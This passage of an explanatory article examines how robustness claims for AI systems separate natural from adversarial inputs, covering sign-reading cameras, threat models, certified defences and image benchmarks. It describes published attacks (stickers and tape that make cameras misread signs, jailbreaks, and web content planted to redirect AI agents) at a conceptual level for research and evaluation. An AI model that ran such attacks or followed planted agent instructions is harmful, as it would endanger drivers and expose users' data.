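# Where to draw the line between natural and adversarial inputs in AI robustness claims

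## What a robustness claim says about inputs

An AI system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs vary or go wrong. A *robustness claim* is a statement that a system does this on a stated set of inputs. Companies make such claims about driver-assistance cameras, spam filters and chatbots, researchers make them about new training methods, and some laws require them. Every such claim leaves out some inputs, often on the ground that they are adversarial. An *adversarial input* is one that someone designed or chose to make the system fail. A *natural input* is one that arises without any such attempt.

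Much of the interest in the distinction goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a neural network mislabel images it had classified correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Since then, some researchers have concentrated on small hostile changes of this sort. Others study noise, blur, bad weather and *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives in use. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers from both groups and found robustness "ill-defined", because each subfield used the word differently.

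### Four road signs

Suppose a carmaker says its sign-reading camera is robust, and the camera then fails on four signs. The first is covered in snow. The second has a sticker on it, put there by a passer-by who wasn't thinking about cars. The third has the same sticker in the same place, but the person who put it there had worked out that it would cause a misreading. The fourth has been knocked over and is lying on the ground. Which of these failures count against the claim?

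Researchers have built something close to the pair of stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. They confined the pattern to patches shaped like graffiti, which people expect on signs and ignore, and included a photograph of a real vandalised stop sign beside their own. The stickers fooled the classifier in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The team had trained the classifier themselves, so these figures do not apply directly to cars on sale.

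### Origin, form and probability

People who call an input adversarial may be relying on its origin (who supplied it and why), its form (how far it is from ordinary data, or how odd it looks), or its probability (how often such an input turns up). Which of the four signs count as adversarial depends on which criterion they use.

| Sign | Origin | Form | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in snow | Natural | Far from an ordinary sign | Common in a northern winter, close to zero elsewhere |
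| Careless sticker | Natural | Near | Stickers are common; this one in this spot is rare |
| Planted sticker | Adversarial | Near, and identical to the careless one | Rare until somebody decides to do it |
| Knocked over | Natural if the wind did it, adversarial if a saboteur did | Far: no upright sign to read | Uncommon but regular |

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, draw the line by origin. They define an adversarial input as one that an attacker intended to cause a mistake, whatever the input itself is like. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems. As Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Article 15(4) covers unintentional errors and faults as robustness, while Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks as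 cybersecurity. This kind of division puts the two stickers under different headings even though the camera receives the same picture from both, so someone has to find out who put a sticker there to know which heading applies.

Form has the advantage that an engineer can measure it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example in its glossary as a "modified testing sample" that induces a model to misclassify or misbehave. The entry doesn't mention intent, so read literally it also covers the careless sticker. (Elsewhere in the document, NIST excludes failures that happen outside adversarial use, which draws the line by origin.) But a line based on form may not always group inputs the way most people would want. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites attacks on sign classifiers that consist of a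 shadow or of natural light, and a tree can also cast a shadow.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which governs systems that read speed limits for drivers, draws the line by the form of the input. Its performance requirements apply at least where signs are of standard design and correctly positioned, show no damage or vandalism that "materially affects their visual properties", and have no snow, dirt or foliage over them. The requirements therefore need not cover snow-covered or fallen signs. A small sticker that every driver ignores but that causes the camera to misread the sign may or may not "materially" affect it, depending on whether the standard is human vision or the camera's.

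Probability looks like the most practical criterion, since a maker can reasonably worry more about what happens often, but an attacker changes how often an input occurs. The planted sticker is one input in many millions until someone puts it up at a busy junction, where every passing car then encounters it. A maker can try to account for this by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reproduce such a calculation for two image classifiers, one undefended and one trained to resist attack. The resistant classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images, so it was the better choice only if attacks of the specified type made up at least 7.1% of use. The calculation is simple, but a maker seldom has good evidence for how often attacks will occur.

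### Average-case and worst-case claims

Write E for the set of inputs on which a system fails, and p for a distribution of inputs, such as all the signs that cars pass in a year. An *average-case claim* is a claim about how often the system fails on inputs drawn from p:

P(x ∈ E) ≤ δ, for x drawn from p.

With δ = 0.01, the system fails on at most 1% of draws. A *worst-case claim* concerns a stated set S of inputs, and holds that none of them makes the system fail:

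x ∉ E, for every x in S.

A single failure inside S refutes the worst-case claim, but individual failures, however many, do not refute an average-case claim. Evidence against an average-case claim has to come from a large enough sample. The European regulation contains an average-case claim. On a test drive, the system must determine the speed limit correctly for at least 90% of the whole route and at least 80% of the part on each of three road types.

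Most experiments on adversarial inputs report a quantity that lies between the two. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define it as the probability that an input drawn from p has no error within distance ε of it. Measuring it involves a worst-case search around each input, but the result is an average over inputs, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about any particular one. The search is also incomplete in practice, because researchers run only specific attacks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, report that attacks reduced the performance of conventional driving networks by 33% to 74%, and that of models that process images and text together by under 8% on average. Different attacks could give different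 results. *Certified robustness* is stricter because it requires a mathematical proof that an output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one.

A system can have a low average error and still make errors near almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the system has to tell which sphere a point lies on.

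Say the system is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, one would pack them into a single round cap at one pole. In 500 dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap with even 1% of the area has to reach almost that far down. Its edge sits at a height of

Φ⁻¹(0.99) / √500 ≈ 2.33 / 22.4 ≈ 0.10

above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is also roughly the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. The matching cap at the opposite pole holds another 1% of the surface, and its edge is about 0.21 from the cap of errors. So 99% of the inputs on the inner sphere lie within 0.21 of an input that the system gets wrong. Any other arrangement of the errors does at least as badly, whatever the design of the system. For scale,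 when the researchers drew 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

They also trained a neural network on this task, tested it on 20 million random points, and found no errors. A deliberate search then found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on the surfaces of the spheres, so every error it found was a legitimate input, as likely to come up as any other point. Only the way the researchers found these inputs was adversarial. Nearby errors were not inevitable, since a network with a simpler design and enough training data learned the task perfectly.

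*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result for points on a sphere but cautions that real images are not spread evenly, that human perception does not follow a simple distance, and that real data may have structure that escapes the argument. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews several similar proofs, which also depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed. For a classifier with a flat boundary between its classes and images of 3,072 numbers each, Ford and colleagues calculate that a 1% error rate under random noise of typical size 5.54 implies an error at distance 0.23, more than twenty times closer. The neural networks they tested on two standard image collections came close to the same relationship. A sign reader that is right 99% of the time under random disturbance may therefore still be easy to mislead for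 someone who can choose the disturbance.

### What an attacker may do, and what a maker should expect

A worst-case claim needs a stated set of inputs. In security work, the set comes from a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions under which the claim is meant to hold. For the road signs, the attacker might want the camera to misread a sign in any way, or in one particular way, such as taking a stop sign for a speed limit. The attacker's knowledge can range from a full copy of the camera's software to nothing. The permitted actions determine the *action space*, the set of inputs that the attacker may submit. Researchers have sorted these spaces from undetectable changes up to no restriction at all. The choice of action space matters because resisting every small sticker does not help the camera when someone knocks the sign over. Gilmer, Adams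 and colleagues point out that knocking a stop sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works, whereas a subtle sticker takes expertise and may fail.

An *adaptive attack* is designed to defeat a particular defence. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the system fails, so it is hard to interpret unless a report says which it counted. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car and the stand-in model used to design the stickers. The attacks had no effect in 28 combinations, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some functions of some cars failed 100% of the time. The low overall rate seems partly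 due to many commercial systems remembering a detected sign until the car has passed it, which means that an attacker who wants to hide a sign must fool the camera at every moment when it could detect the sign. The claim "the camera is robust" can therefore be true of the car as a whole even if its recognition software can be fooled.

Chatbots raise the same question with text instead of signs. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* does so across a wide range of harmful tasks. Someone may type a jailbreak by accident, using the same words that another person found after a week of trying.

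Product law considers what the maker of a product intended and what it should have expected. *Intended use* is the use for which the maker designed or marketed the product. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but should have expected, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving well on its own. A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design, rather than its manufacture, for which the maker can be held liable. Foreseeable inputs can be natural or adversarial. Vandalism is deliberate, for example, but a company that sells a sign-reading camera can expect some signs to be vandalised.

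### Lines drawn too narrowly, too widely or too late

A robustness claim that excludes too many inputs is empty. For example, no evidence could count against a maker's promise that its system reads every sign correctly except those it misreads. The European regulation avoids this problem because a system can fail the 90% test on clean, upright signs, though passing is little evidence that it can read the four signs above. A claim still has to exclude some inputs, or no system could meet it. No camera can read a sign that somebody has taken away, so a car has to cope with missing signs by some other means.

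The timing of the exclusion matters as much as its breadth. In 2020 the security firm McAfee published an experiment in which it put a strip of black tape across the first digit of a 35 mph sign. CBS News's *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reported that two 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85 and sped up under cruise control. Mobileye, the Intel division that made the camera technology, responded that the altered sign could have fooled human drivers too. According to Digital Trends, Intel disputed on that ground that the tape was an adversarial attack. In another experiment, a drone projected a false street sign and a car's camera system accepted it. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reported that Mobileye executives then said this was not "spoofing", a word they reserved for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. Together,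 the two responses would exclude from a robustness claim both inputs that fool people and inputs that people recognise as attacks, leaving only the narrow class that a person reads correctly without noticing anything wrong.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019) used stickers on the road surface to lead a car into the oncoming lane. Tesla called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. That reason would apply equally to a failure to recognize a snow-covered sign or a clean one. A maker may fairly claim only that the car is safe with an attentive driver, but testing that claim takes evidence about the car and driver together, including how often real drivers notice the error and take over in time.

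## Threat models and mathematical guarantees

Most research on adversarial images has used one threat model, which defines adversarial inputs by how much they differ from an original image. The attacker receives an image x with correct label y, picked at random from a test set. The attacker may add any change d of size at most a fixed number ε, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues pointed to more than fifty papers on defences that used this threat model, often without stating it.

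Researchers measure the size of d with a *norm*, a formula that combines the changes to all the pixels into one number. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of d is the largest change to any single pixel. Under the ℓ0 norm, it is the number of pixels that change. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within ε of x form a *ball* around it. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range.

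### From a search to a score

An attacker who follows the rule searches for the most damaging permitted change:

d* = arg max L(f(x + d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the classifier and L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Researchers run the search on each test image and work out the share of images that fail:

robust error = E[1(f(x + d*) ≠ y)], for (x, y) drawn from p.

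The term 1(…) equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. E is the average over images drawn from p, the distribution of natural inputs. Accuracy under attack is 1 minus the robust error.

Accuracy under attack is an average over test images and guarantees nothing about any particular image. If a classifier has 60% accuracy under attack on 1,000 test images, the attack found a harmful change for 400 of them, and a new image may resemble either those 400 or the other 600. Even zero robust error on the test set would not show how the classifier behaves near images outside it.

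The researchers also cannot be sure of the 600, because finding the true maximum is computationally intractable in general and their searches may miss the worst change. The reported figure is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error on the test set, and later attacks found higher error in 18 published defences.

The rule also stops the attacker from choosing x. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong. Many defences against small changes make more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended classifier does, so they are more vulnerable to this attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed. He argued that an ordinary test set may not resemble the conditions of use, and that security depends less on how common errors are than on whether an attacker can find them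 easily and repeat them.

Two reports of the same experiment can also give different numbers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy under attack as a share of all test images, but counts the success rate of an untargeted attack only among images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack leaves 40 correct, its accuracy under attack is 40% and the attack success rate is 50%. Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models against 15 attacks and found that the ranking of two defences could reverse when ε changed. A robustness claim of this type therefore needs to state the norm, ε and the attack.

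### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues proposed starting from what real attackers can do. They distinguished five action spaces and looked for a product or service that fit each one.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
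| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

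The human in each example determines how subtle the attacker has to be. People who watch the boxing match for free are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a thick border. The guards would stop someone in an obvious mask, but they don't know the visitor's real face, so the disguise doesn't have to resemble it. A thief alone with a stolen phone has to get past its lock but doesn't need to be subtle, because no one is watching.

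Small changes under a norm come closest to the indistinguishable row, but the fit is poor. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change under any of the usual norms. And when two altered images are at the same ℓ2 distance from the original, one can look almost untouched while the other looks plainly damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change. Subtlety often helps because it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make an obvious one. Their main example is a knocked-over stop sign, which is unreadable in any light, whereas a subtle pattern on a sign has to keep working as the light and viewing angle change.

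They reject several other popular examples for similar reasons. Someone might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but the misreading could lead a person to check the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the human reviewer as well. A forged cheque that fools only the bank's software will fail as soon as a clerk compares the image with the transaction.

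They also tested what was then the leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts to break it under the ℓ∞ rule. When they changed only the background of each image and left the digit readable, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, it took a median of six tries to cause an error. The defence's strong results under the ℓ∞ rule were therefore no evidence that it was robust to other changes that preserve an image's content.

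### What the small-change rule is good for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue for the rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences that Goodfellow also co-wrote. They accept that limits on a norm do not match real threats well. They argue mainly that a claim needs some precise limit, because without a threat model a proposed defence is "often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the limit is vague, the defence's designer can dismiss any failure as an unfair test. A claim with no limit is already false, because an attacker could tamper with the classifier's memory.

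The same reasoning limits what critics can claim. Suppose a maker claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues hold that a critic who finds a harmful change of ℓ∞ size 0.1 has learned something useful about the system, but has refuted the claim only if the change also has ℓ2 size below 1.5. This protects a maker who stated the limit in advance, but not one who added it after a failure, as in the disputes over tape on road signs.

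They also give reasons to study worst cases that have nothing to do with security. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001.

A deliberate search might quickly find a failure that random testing misses, and if a capable searcher finds nothing, that is better evidence of reliability than passing a million random tests. Such searches also help researchers study how classifiers work. Classifiers that match people on ordinary images can do worse than guessing after changes that barely affect people's accuracy, which suggests that they recognise objects differently from people.

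Gilmer and colleagues had already allowed for research of this kind, so the two papers disagree mostly about how much people who want secure systems can learn from the small-change rule. Carlini and colleagues think that a system that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the best defences inside the ball did not carry over to other threats. Both can be right, in which case only failing the test is informative. Even a failure is weaker evidence when a real attacker can't set individual pixels. An attacker with stickers can change the image only through a camera, and most published sticker attacks had no effect on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

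### Threat models in 2025 and 2026

Work on images still uses the ball, but specifies in more detail what the attacker knows. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the attacker the classifier's full design, all its parameters and the original image. The attacker doesn't know the random noise the defence adds, because the defence draws new noise for every query. This follows a rule from cryptography that Carlini and colleagues recommend: assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only what the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract.

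Some researchers have adapted the perturbation ball to text. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker looks for an insertion that makes an undesirable response as likely as possible, subject to a limit on the insertion's complexity. The measure of complexity determines which insertions the limit excludes. A short, plain sentence can change a request completely, so a low limit does not ensure that the meaning stays the same.

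More often, threat models for chatbots define the action space by access, meaning which parts of the system the attacker can write to. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which covers 26 models, the attacker can submit a single text prompt, with no second turn, no access to the system's instructions and no control over how the model picks its words. The prompt doesn't have to stay close to any original. The study tests only requests in verse, without further tuning. This isolates the effect of literary form, but the tests cover a much narrower range of prompts than the assumed attacker could submit.

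*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, covers both attackers who can see a model's internals and attackers who cannot. It excludes anyone who can retrain the model, see its training data or write the opening words of its answer, because it concerns the model's own behaviour and not outside manipulation. That exclusion suits the survey's purpose, but a company whose customers can write those opening words couldn't rely on the results for a claim about its product.

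*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes two kinds of attacker against AI agents, which read documents and operate other software. The first is the user, who can send a limited number of messages. The second publishes content that the agent will read, such as a web page, and can change only that content, not the user's harmless task. Both attackers know the task and can inspect the agent's tools, but not its private instructions or safety logic. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out a harmful action, such as exposing protected data.

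A limit on what an attacker can access is easier to check than a limit on how an input looks. An engineer can usually establish whether outsiders can edit a web page that an agent reads, but whether a sentence looks suspicious is a matter of judgement. Defining the threat by access also reduces the need to know where an input came from. The set of all single prompts contains every ordinary question and every jailbreak, so a worst-case claim about that set would cover a harmful prompt regardless of who typed it or why. But the set is so large that no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of it, and mathematical proofs have so far mostly dealt with sets of a simpler shape.

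### Why errors in random noise imply errors nearby

The ball does have the advantage that its geometry allows exact calculation. Ford and colleagues used this to connect errors that occur by chance with errors an attacker looks for.

Take a correctly classified image x and add random noise, by drawing a separate number for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose first that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance t from x. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it by more than t in the one direction that points straight at the boundary. In that direction the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, so

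μ = 1 − Φ(t/σ), which gives t = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, this gives the distance of 0.23 mentioned earlier (0.1 × 2.33).

Real boundaries are not flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the result to any shape. The set of points that the classifier gets wrong can be enlarged by adding every point within distance t of it. The enlarged set is at least as probable under the noise as it would be if the original set had a flat boundary and the same μ. In the flat case, the enlargement moves the boundary up to x, and a plane through x has half of all noisy copies on each side. So for any classifier with a 1% error rate under this noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

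The noise itself is far larger than 0.23. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the typical length of the noise is

σ√n = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39.

A typical noisy copy is therefore at a distance of about 39 from the original image but only 0.23 from an error, roughly 170 times closer.

The theorem applies to noisy copies, not to the clean image x. For example, a classifier could be right about everything within a distance of 38.96 from x and wrong about everything beyond it. About 1% of noisy copies would then fall in the outer region. Because the length of the noise varies so little in this many dimensions, most other copies would lie within a few tenths of that region, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be almost 39 away from the nearest error.

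Most of the real classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested did not behave like this. For one photograph, a classifier mislabeled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The flat-boundary formula predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246 from the clean image, and a search found one at 0.189. One exception was a handwritten-digit network trained to resist attacks. It withstood small changes better but did no better in noise.

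These results weaken one common use of the word "adversarial". A maker who knows that a classifier makes errors in random noise can't treat small harmful changes as a separate fault that only an attacker creates. Both come from the same set of errors, and the error rate measured in noise is evidence of how near those errors are. If the maker claims that typical noisy copies have no error within 0.23, a true error rate of 1% refutes the claim without any attack.

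But the attacker's intention still affects how often the nearby errors occur. Random noise with a total length of 0.23 would almost never reach a flat boundary 0.23 away, because it would have to point almost straight at the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, the noise's standard deviation in that direction would be only 1/388 of the distance to the boundary. An attacker who knows the classifier can calculate the right direction. The derivation also covers only one artificial kind of noise, so it can't be used to estimate how often a classifier fails in snow. Nor does it give any reason to think that fixing the classifier's errors on noisy images would help it classify a sign on the ground.

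### Randomised smoothing

If errors on noisy images indicate how close the decision boundary is, a low error rate might prove that the boundary is far away. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turned this idea into a form of certified robustness. Its method builds a new classifier that labels an image by running an existing classifier on many noisy copies of the image and returning the most common answer.

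Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With noise of σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58.

The proof uses the original classifier that is easiest to attack given these probabilities, which again has a flat boundary. If the attacker moves the image a distance r straight towards the boundary, the top answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). At r = 0.58 this is Φ(2.33 − 2.33) = 0.5, where the top answer ties with its rival. Every other classifier with the same probabilities keeps its top answer for at least that distance. The method therefore needs no information about how the original classifier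 works and applies to networks of any size.

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.23, the same distance as in Ford and colleagues' result. The results are compatible because they concern different classifiers. The original classifier may make an error within 0.23 of a typical noisy copy, while the majority vote over many noisy copies stays the same.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit for its probability. They capped the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%, and the procedure abstained when the evidence was too weak. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ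 (0.95 for σ = 0.25) even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

A radius of 0.58 allows only small changes to an image. An attacker could use all of it to change one pixel value by 148 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, or spread it evenly over all 150,528 values and change each by less than half a level. The certificate doesn't cover snow on a sign, or a one-pixel shift of the whole picture if that changes the image by more than 0.58.

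A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have a valid certificate for that mistake. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified at a given radius, which is again an average over images. An attacker may also be able to make the smoothed classifier abstain by moving an image to a point where the top two answers are nearly tied. If a car has to stop whenever its sign reader abstains, causing an abstention could be enough for the attacker.

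Cohen and colleagues proved that if one knows only p_A and p_B, the changes that Gaussian noise can certify are exactly those inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R. The ℓ2 ball therefore comes from the mathematics of the noise rather than from a study of attackers, so one still has to check whether any real attacker is confined to it.

### Certified defences now

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2. The figures have since improved modestly. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2. Even at radius 2, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over a standard 224-by-224 image can alter each color value by only about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. Roughly three-quarters of the test images have no certificate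 for a correct answer at that radius.

Another approach avoids random sampling, and therefore sampling error, by limiting how fast a network's output can change. Suppose the sign of a score decides between two classes, and the score can change by at most K per unit of distance. An image with score s then keeps its class within a distance of |s|/K. Engineers can bound K for a whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers, but the product is often so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the bound tight by building the network from operations that never increase distances. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of the kind had at most 32 million, and gained up to 8 percentage points in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.

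Smoothing still requires a lot of computation, which Zargarbashi and colleagues put at about 2,000 model runs per input. They argue that this is wasteful because most inputs are clean. They replace the full certificate with a quick check, which they tune on a sample of natural inputs. This cuts the certification step from 1,950 runs to one, and the whole process from 2,000 to 51. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, 56% of images passed the check, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

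In exchange, they give up the guarantee for each individual input. They prove that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs (5% in this experiment) will pass the check even though an attacker has changed the answer. This limit holds even if the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input, but only if the original inputs come from the same distribution as the tuning sample. The proof gives no separate guarantee for any class or group of inputs, so an attacker who can choose the original image may pick a kind for which the check works badly. The saving therefore depends on an assumption about natural inputs, although the guarantee concerns adversarial ones.

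Certificates for individual images avoid that assumption, but any promise about how many future images will receive one depends on the distribution. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, state the promise in a form that includes both parts. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if

P(some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y) ≤ δ, for (x, y) drawn from p.

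They cite impossibility results according to which certification is inherently difficult without assumptions about p. Their own method assumes that a pretrained network turns images into features that form a roughly bell-shaped cluster for each class, and they prove a bound on how much certified accuracy can fall when the features don't fit this assumption exactly. Distribution shift could therefore undermine a claim about robustness to attackers even if the attackers did nothing new.

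Text is harder to certify than images because words have no natural counterpart to a slight change in brightness. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that the normally distributed noise used for images is not well defined for text. The paper also assumes that the operator's instructions are fixed and that the attacker can change only the user's query. A certificate under these assumptions would not cover attacks in a web page that an agent reads, unless the page counts as part of the query.

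An earlier method, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once at least k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. It tested two kinds of jailbreak, one computed from the model's internals and one phrased in ordinary language, and their success fell gradually as more characters changed, without dropping to zero at any fixed number. The paper replaces the assumption with a curve fitted to observed attacks. This is more realistic, but the resulting guarantee covers only attacks that follow the curve, and a jailbreak designed to survive character changes may not follow it.

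### When the right answer changes inside the ball

All these certificates guarantee that a classifier's answer stays constant throughout the ball, which is desirable only if the correct answer is constant there too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the correct answer may change within the ball. With handwritten digits, changing just 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5, so a classifier that still answered "3" would pass the robustness test but misread the digit.

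To produce such images automatically, they took a digit and found the nearest example of a different digit in the data, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that example as far as the ε limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

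The team then tried these images on a classifier mathematically proven to be 87% accurate under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatic images but agreed with the human labels for only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but its definition of accuracy counted the original label as correct for every image within 0.4 of the original, including images that people now read as another digit.

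Stronger defences made this problem worse. On automatically generated images that people now labelled differently from the originals, an undefended classifier matched the human labels 51% of the time at the 0.4 limit. A defended classifier with 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of that size matched them only 8% of the time. A smaller ε would avoid this problem but would exclude many larger changes that don't affect how people label an image, such as the background patterns that caused the digit classifier to make errors in the tests by Gilmer and colleagues.

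A better measure of distance would place every image of a 3 closer to other 3s than to any 5, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly. Anyone who had such a measure could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. A maker who draws the line by distance therefore has to choose a radius that will be too large or too small for some inputs, and justify it for the task.

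The radii in current certificates for photographs are probably too small for this to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, using ℓ2 changes of 19 and 22. The certificates described above reach about 2. But a smaller object would take a smaller change to replace, so the safe radius for a distant road sign could be well below the radius for a bird that fills the frame.

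## Experiments with inputs no attacker designed

A certificate covers a small region around one image, but most of the images a system receives in use are new. Researchers who study natural failures therefore need new test images. They have repeated the procedure used to collect an older test set, simulated bad conditions digitally, and searched for ordinary photographs that a model gets wrong. The best-known tests of each kind build on ImageNet, whose standard test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes.

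### New photographs by the old recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for images from a similar period. At least ten online workers looked at each image and decided whether it showed the class in question, and the researchers then removed mistakes by hand.

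Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance differences between samples of this size would explain about one point of the drop.

One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the original 50,000 images. In that case the newest networks, which had been through the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line fitted the results closely:

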